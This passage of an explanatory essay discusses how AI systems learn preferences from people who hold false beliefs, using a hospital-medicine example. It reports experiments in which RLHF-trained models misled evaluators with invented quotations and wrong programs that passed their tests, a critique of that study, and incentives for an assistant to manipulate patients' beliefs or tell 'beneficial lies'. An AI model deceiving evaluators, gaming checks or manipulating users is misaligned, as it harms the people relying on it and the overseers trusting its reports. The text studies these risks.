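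The best-known experiment with real people is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. For the questions, they tried one reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and another fitted to people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

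Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for judging correctly. A false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator accepts as right.

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positives, before and after |
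|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. With the first kind of training, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on answers both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests more often. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the outputs did become more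 correct, and false positives rose much less.

Wen and colleagues presented this as something that ordinary training does by itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The software had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. They had another language model check the remaining text, which was not enough to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward models never received the story. A model without the information needed to find the answer will be right about half the time whatever it does, so it can get more reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code themselves, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

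They repeated the training on questions with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole story and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the original model couldn't improve, while the use of an older model or the lack of reasoning may have contributed to the decline.

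Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so we don't know how often people would accept the repaired model's remaining mistakes. They found milder cuts in the programming task, which left about a third of the problem descriptions incomplete, but they didn't run a corrected version. Wen and colleagues told them that the limits were part of the design, because real evaluators often can't read everything either. That is true of many evaluators, but the original paper didn't mention the cuts, and a developer would normally let the model read the story it had to answer questions about.

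The figures in the table still show that people accepted more wrong answers after this training, but they are weak evidence that training on human approval usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't doubt that the incentive exists, and say that systems trained on users' reactions have misled those users. The experiment and its correction together suggest that the incentive is likely to matter most when the model can't get the right answer and the evaluator can't check. A hospital assistant would be in that position if it couldn't get medicine A and reported to doctors who never visited the ward.

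A theoretical paper, *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), considers evaluators trying to pick the better informed of two systems. Even so, an uninformed system has an incentive to invent an answer that the evaluator will choose. If correct answers tend to lie close together and one system starts with a better reputation, the invented answers cluster on safe ones that match what the evaluator already expects. An evaluator would have trouble telling these from an informed system's answers.

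## Learning the belief behind a preference and acting on it

When the hospital's staff approve of doses that no patient took, their approval is still good evidence of what they want, as long as the assistant knows what they believed had happened. It can then learn that they want patients to take their medicine, not that they want someone to fill in the record. It is hard to find out what the staff believed, and to decide what to do if they were wrong.

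### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré propose modelling the evaluator's beliefs and assigning her feedback to the behaviour she thinks she saw. If the system accounts for her mistaking the robot hand's hovering for a grasp, it should learn to reward grasping.

They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the hand holds the ball". Let λ*ₖ* be how strongly feature *k* is really present, ε*ₖ* how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and *Rₖ* how much she likes it. Then

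true worth = Σ λ*ₖ* · *Rₖ*  and  her rating = Σ ε*ₖ* · *Rₖ*

The same *Rₖ* appear in both sums, so the system can work them out from her ratings and beliefs, then combine them with the facts.

The equations also work for beliefs about what will follow, if we count the expected result as a feature. Suppose the staff see a nurse hand over a medicine but not what happens next. Like Ron, they think that B cures 80% of patients and A 30%, and they rate the two scenes 80 and 30. They also rate a recording in which a patient takes B and stays ill, and give it 0. The assistant now has three equations:

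*R*_B + 0.8*R*_recovery = 80
*R*_A + 0.3*R*_recovery = 30
*R*_B = 0

So recovery is worth 100 to them and neither medicine is worth anything in itself. With the true cure rates, A is worth 90 and B is worth 10. But if the assistant wrongly assumed that the staff knew the true rates, it would solve the same equations with 0.1 and 0.9. It would conclude that recovery is worth 800 to them and that giving anybody A is worth −690 in itself. It would then go on supplying B.

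The method therefore needs an accurate account of the evaluator's beliefs, and those beliefs must have been varied enough. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates four programs and misses the security flaw in one of them. Her ratings then fit any reward for security flaws, even a positive one. If she also rates a program whose flaw she does notice, the system can work out how much she dislikes flaws and apply that to the one she missed. She can miss some faults as long as she sometimes catches each kind. Lang and Forré prove that the system can recover the true worth of all behaviour if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed in. Prior knowledge of what she likes can make up for some missing examples.

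Nobody can write down everything an evaluator believes, so Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model in her place. Developers might prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that may have her blind spots. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it. The method relies on the model's internal representations, and a model can imitate what a person would say without those representations containing her mistakes.

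### People who are still learning

Sometimes a system can wait for people to correct their own beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that observes someone learning what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The predictor observes only her choices, not the rewards she experiences.

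They first assume only that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then do almost as well as she does by guessing that her last choice is best. In a task with a single repeated choice, its total loss is at most 1 more than the upper limit on hers. In a task with several situations, it can remember her last choice in each.

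But they also prove that no method can guarantee learning how much such a person likes each option, however many of the person's choices it uses. For example, if a viewer tries each kind of film once and then watches only thrillers, her choices don't show how much more she likes thrillers. The same problem would arise if Alice never chose ice cream.

The predictor can learn more from someone who keeps making occasional mistakes. Suppose the viewer follows the choice formula used in reward learning, and thrillers are worth 2 more to her than comedies. For the first 20 evenings she thinks they are equally good and picks thrillers half the time. After that she learns the true difference and picks them 88% of the time. If the predictor converts her overall share of thrillers into a difference in reward, it will typically estimate 1.4 after 100 evenings and 1.9 after 1,000, because the early choices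 become a smaller share of the total. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging works in general, provided her estimates approach the truth fast enough and the rewards add up to a known total. The total is necessary because the predictor can infer only differences in reward from choices.

This is little help with Ron, who will take one medicine once and may never find out whether the other would have worked better. Longer tasks are also a problem because the predictor estimates each action's value, not its reward. It may therefore learn which means an experienced person uses without learning what she uses them for.

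### Asking what someone would want if a belief were false

A more direct method is to ask people "what would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?" Kazeev and Phan (2026) describe questions of this form in *Position*. They credit the idea to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), though the wording is Kazeev and Phan's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the broader aim of satisfying the preferences people would have if they were better informed, and regard it as a partial solution.

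A nurse might ask Ron which medicine he would want if B cured only one patient in ten. If he says A, his preference for B depends on his belief about the cure rate, and she can record it with that condition. If he says he would still want B because he promised his sister he would try it first, she has avoided a serious mistake. Alice's assistant could ask what she would eat if ice cream were as healthy as vegetables, without waiting for that to become true.

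Such a question asks for a conditional preference, so Ron can answer it without giving up his belief. But it works only if the nurse has thought of the right belief, and there may be many beliefs to consider. Ten beliefs, each true or false, make 1,024 combinations. Ron also has to imagine the case as she intends it. If he supposes that B is useless, he may also suppose that the doctor who recommended it is incompetent, and refuse A because the same doctor would be giving it. He may also make up his answer on the spot, as the toothpaste shopper did.

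### Stating and showing

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI better in words or by their choices. They analysed the results of 267 American adults recruited online. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices from the person's earlier choices, and another from the written instructions.

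The copy that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, the copy that read the instructions 71%, and the model with no information about the person 65%. The advantage of choices over instructions was statistically clear but small, about 0.4 more correct predictions out of 13. Just two choices were as useful as the instructions if they came from the more difficult pairs.

| Which conveyed more | Share of people |
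|---|---|
| Their choices | 46% |
| Their written instructions | 28% |
| Neither | 27% |

People were poor judges of which group they were in. When asked which copy should act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than half. The trouble seems to be in writing the instructions. When Claude wrote them instead, from a person's 13 choices, the predictions were right 73% of the time. The gap was also widest for people who often made choices like Frieda's, which no set of utilities for money can explain, perhaps because their attitudes to risk are harder to put into words.

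None of this shows that choices are a better guide to beliefs about means and ends. Ellis and Huang told everyone the probability of each prize, so people had little room to disagree about what a lottery would lead to, and their choices revealed how they felt about risk. Ron has the probabilities wrong, and watching him choose B repeatedly would not reveal that. One sentence from him, such as "I want B because it cures this", would be more useful. To test whether choices or instructions are the better guide to beliefs, researchers would have to give people different information about the odds, collect both, and see which better helped an AI predict what people chose after learning the truth.

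### Three responses to a false belief

Suppose the assistant has learned that Ron wants B because he thinks it will cure him. It has also read a laboratory report that puts his chance of being cured at 0.9 with A and 0.1 with B. It could obey him and supply B. It could tell him about the report and supply whatever he then asks for. Or it could supply A, predicting that he would ask for A if he believed the report.

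The report might be wrong, for instance because somebody mixed up the samples. Suppose Ron's own figures are then correct, 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B. Suppose also that he would change his mind 80% of the time if the report were right but only 30% of the time if it were wrong, since he may know something about his own case. A cure is worth 100, as before.

| Response | If the report is right | If Ron is right |
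|---|---|---|
| Obey him | 10 | 80 |
| Tell him, then do as he asks | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 80 = 65 |
| Supply A | 90 | 30 |

The response that gives him the best chance of recovery depends on how likely the report is to be right. Obeying is best if that probability is below about 0.19, telling him is best between 0.19 and 0.69, and supplying A is best above 0.69. At 0.95, the values are about 14 for obeying, 74 for telling him and 87 for supplying A.

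So if only recovery counts, a confident assistant should override Ron. The objections to full-information theories don't help him much here, but there are better reasons for telling him. First, the 0.95 is the assistant's own estimate. If the assistant is right only 60% of the time when it is this confident, the three responses are really worth 38, 70 and 66, and telling him is best.

The table also leaves out everything Ron cares about except recovery. If he had promised his sister to try B, he would say so when the assistant told him about the report. An assistant that silently supplied A would never learn about the promise, and it would also be overriding his refusal of A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person prefers, and that it helps him make the most informed choice he can when the choice is hard. They don't defend simple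 obedience, since they think people's values can take priority over their immediate requests.

Telling people has drawbacks too. An assistant that questioned every doubtful belief would be exhausting, and the toothpaste shopper, who loses only 1 by buying the wrong tube, might prefer it to keep quiet. The assistant also can't tell Ron anything if he is unconscious. It then has to act on a prediction, which will be much better grounded if Ron has already said what he would want if B didn't work.

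### When the system is the one in error

In one common design, an AI forms its own beliefs and learns only tastes from the person it serves. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the AI and the person may make different decisions even if their tastes are identical, because their beliefs differ. Such an assistant would agree with Ron that recovery is what matters, and would give him A. If the report belonged to another patient, giving him A would reduce his chance of a cure from 0.8 to 0.3.

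Such a design throws away evidence, because Ron's belief may itself be a clue to the facts. He might object that B cured the same infection last year, or that nobody ever took a sample from him. On the figures above, he sticks to B 20% of the time when the report is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. If the assistant was 60% sure of the report, his objection should lower its confidence to

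(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.3

A gives him the better chance only if the report is more than about 38% likely to be right, so the assistant should now agree with him that B is better. If it had started out 90% sure the report was right, the same objection would have lowered its confidence only to 72%. It would still think he was making a mistake, but it would have good reason to ask the laboratory for another test.

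### Incentives to change what people believe

An assistant that talks to Ron about his beliefs can also mislead him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an AI that collects reward across many tasks has an incentive to persuade its user to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy. Suppose the hospital scores its assistant by how often patients get the medicine they ask for, and B is in stock 95% of the time but A only 60%. The assistant then scores 0.35 more, on average, for a patient who asks for B than for one who asks for A. This gives it an incentive to say nothing to Ron and to persuade other patients that B works.

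Instrumental preferences are especially vulnerable to this kind of manipulation because the assistant doesn't have to change patients' ultimate goal, which is to recover. A safeguard that checked only for changes in ultimate goals would not detect it.

Scoring the assistant by recoveries removes this incentive but creates another, which Kazeev and Phan call the "paternalism loophole". People often do better with inflated hopes, so a system that optimises outcomes may learn to tell beneficial lies. If the assistant told Ron that A never fails, he might agree to take it 95% of the time instead of 80%, which would raise his expected utility from 74 to 86 when the report is right. Kazeev and Phan think a system should treat honesty as a limit on its actions and never weigh honesty against the benefits of a lie. The system may still choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor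 does.

### The epistemic integrity constraint

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose several limits on how an AI may influence people over time. One of them, which they call epistemic integrity, concerns the factual beliefs that preferences depend on. They had found in earlier research that students' educational preferences can rest on inaccurate folk theories, and change when somebody corrects these. Their constraint is that, for each such belief, the expected error must not grow from one step to the next:

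E[error(*b*ₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(*b*ₜ)

where *b*ₜ is the belief at time *t*. A system may also reduce errors where it has reliable evidence. The constraint covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements, and Kanwal and Tran want developers to apply it cautiously where the evidence is poor.

They don't specify how to measure error. Suppose we use the squared difference between a believed cure rate and the true one. Ron's error is (0.8 − 0.1)² = 0.49 for B and (0.3 − 0.9)² = 0.36 for A.

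| What the assistant does | Error about A | Error about B | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing to Ron | Stays at 0.36 | Stays at 0.49 | Yes |
| Shows Ron the report, which he believes | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Yes |
| Tells Ron that A never fails | Falls to 0.01 | Stays at 0.49 | Yes |
| Persuades a well-informed patient that B cures 80% | Stays at 0 | Rises from 0 to 0.49 | No |

The constraint rules out the manipulation that makes patients easier to satisfy. It allows all three responses to Ron's false belief, since an assistant that obeys him or quietly supplies A leaves his errors unchanged. It also allows the beneficial lie, because believing that A always works is closer to the truth than what he believed before. A developer who wanted to rule out that lie would need a separate honesty requirement, like Kazeev and Phan's.

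The constraint also depends on measuring error correctly. If the laboratory mixed up the samples and Ron was right about B, an assistant that talked him out of his belief would record a fall in error from 0.49 to 0, when the error had risen from 0 to 0.49. Someone other than the assistant has to be able to check the figures.

Another limit that Kanwal and Tran propose could prevent a system from correcting Ron. It would restrict how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with what would have happened under some baseline. They count preferences about means, and the report reverses Ron's preference between the medicines in a single conversation. If the baseline is an assistant that says nothing, a strict limit would forbid showing him the report. If the baseline is a competent doctor, who would have shown it to him anyway, the limit wouldn't apply.

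### Whether accuracy should depend on preferences at all

Kazeev and Phan think that asking people what they would want if a belief were false improves on ordinary feedback, but that it "still routes accuracy through preference". People say they want accurate answers, but when they rate answers they reward the ones that fit what they already believe. Their errors are also systematic, so averaging over many raters won't remove them. For example, most people in rich countries underestimate the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. Kazeev and Phan would instead test a system's accuracy against reality, by checking how well its forecasts turn out and whether the things it calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time.

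This seems right about the cure rates. Whether B works doesn't depend on what anyone wants to hear, and an assistant that learned medicine from patients' approval would be dangerous. But the objection is weaker against the counterfactual question, which asks Ron what he would want if B failed, not whether it does. The assistant can get the facts from the laboratory and still need Ron to tell it what they mean for him. Kazeev and Phan largely accept this, since they say the user's goal determines how to measure a good result.

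Testing against reality doesn't settle what to do in a particular case either. An assistant that is right about 90% of the things it calls 90% likely passes the test perfectly but is still wrong about one patient in ten, and it can't tell from its score whether Ron is one of those patients.
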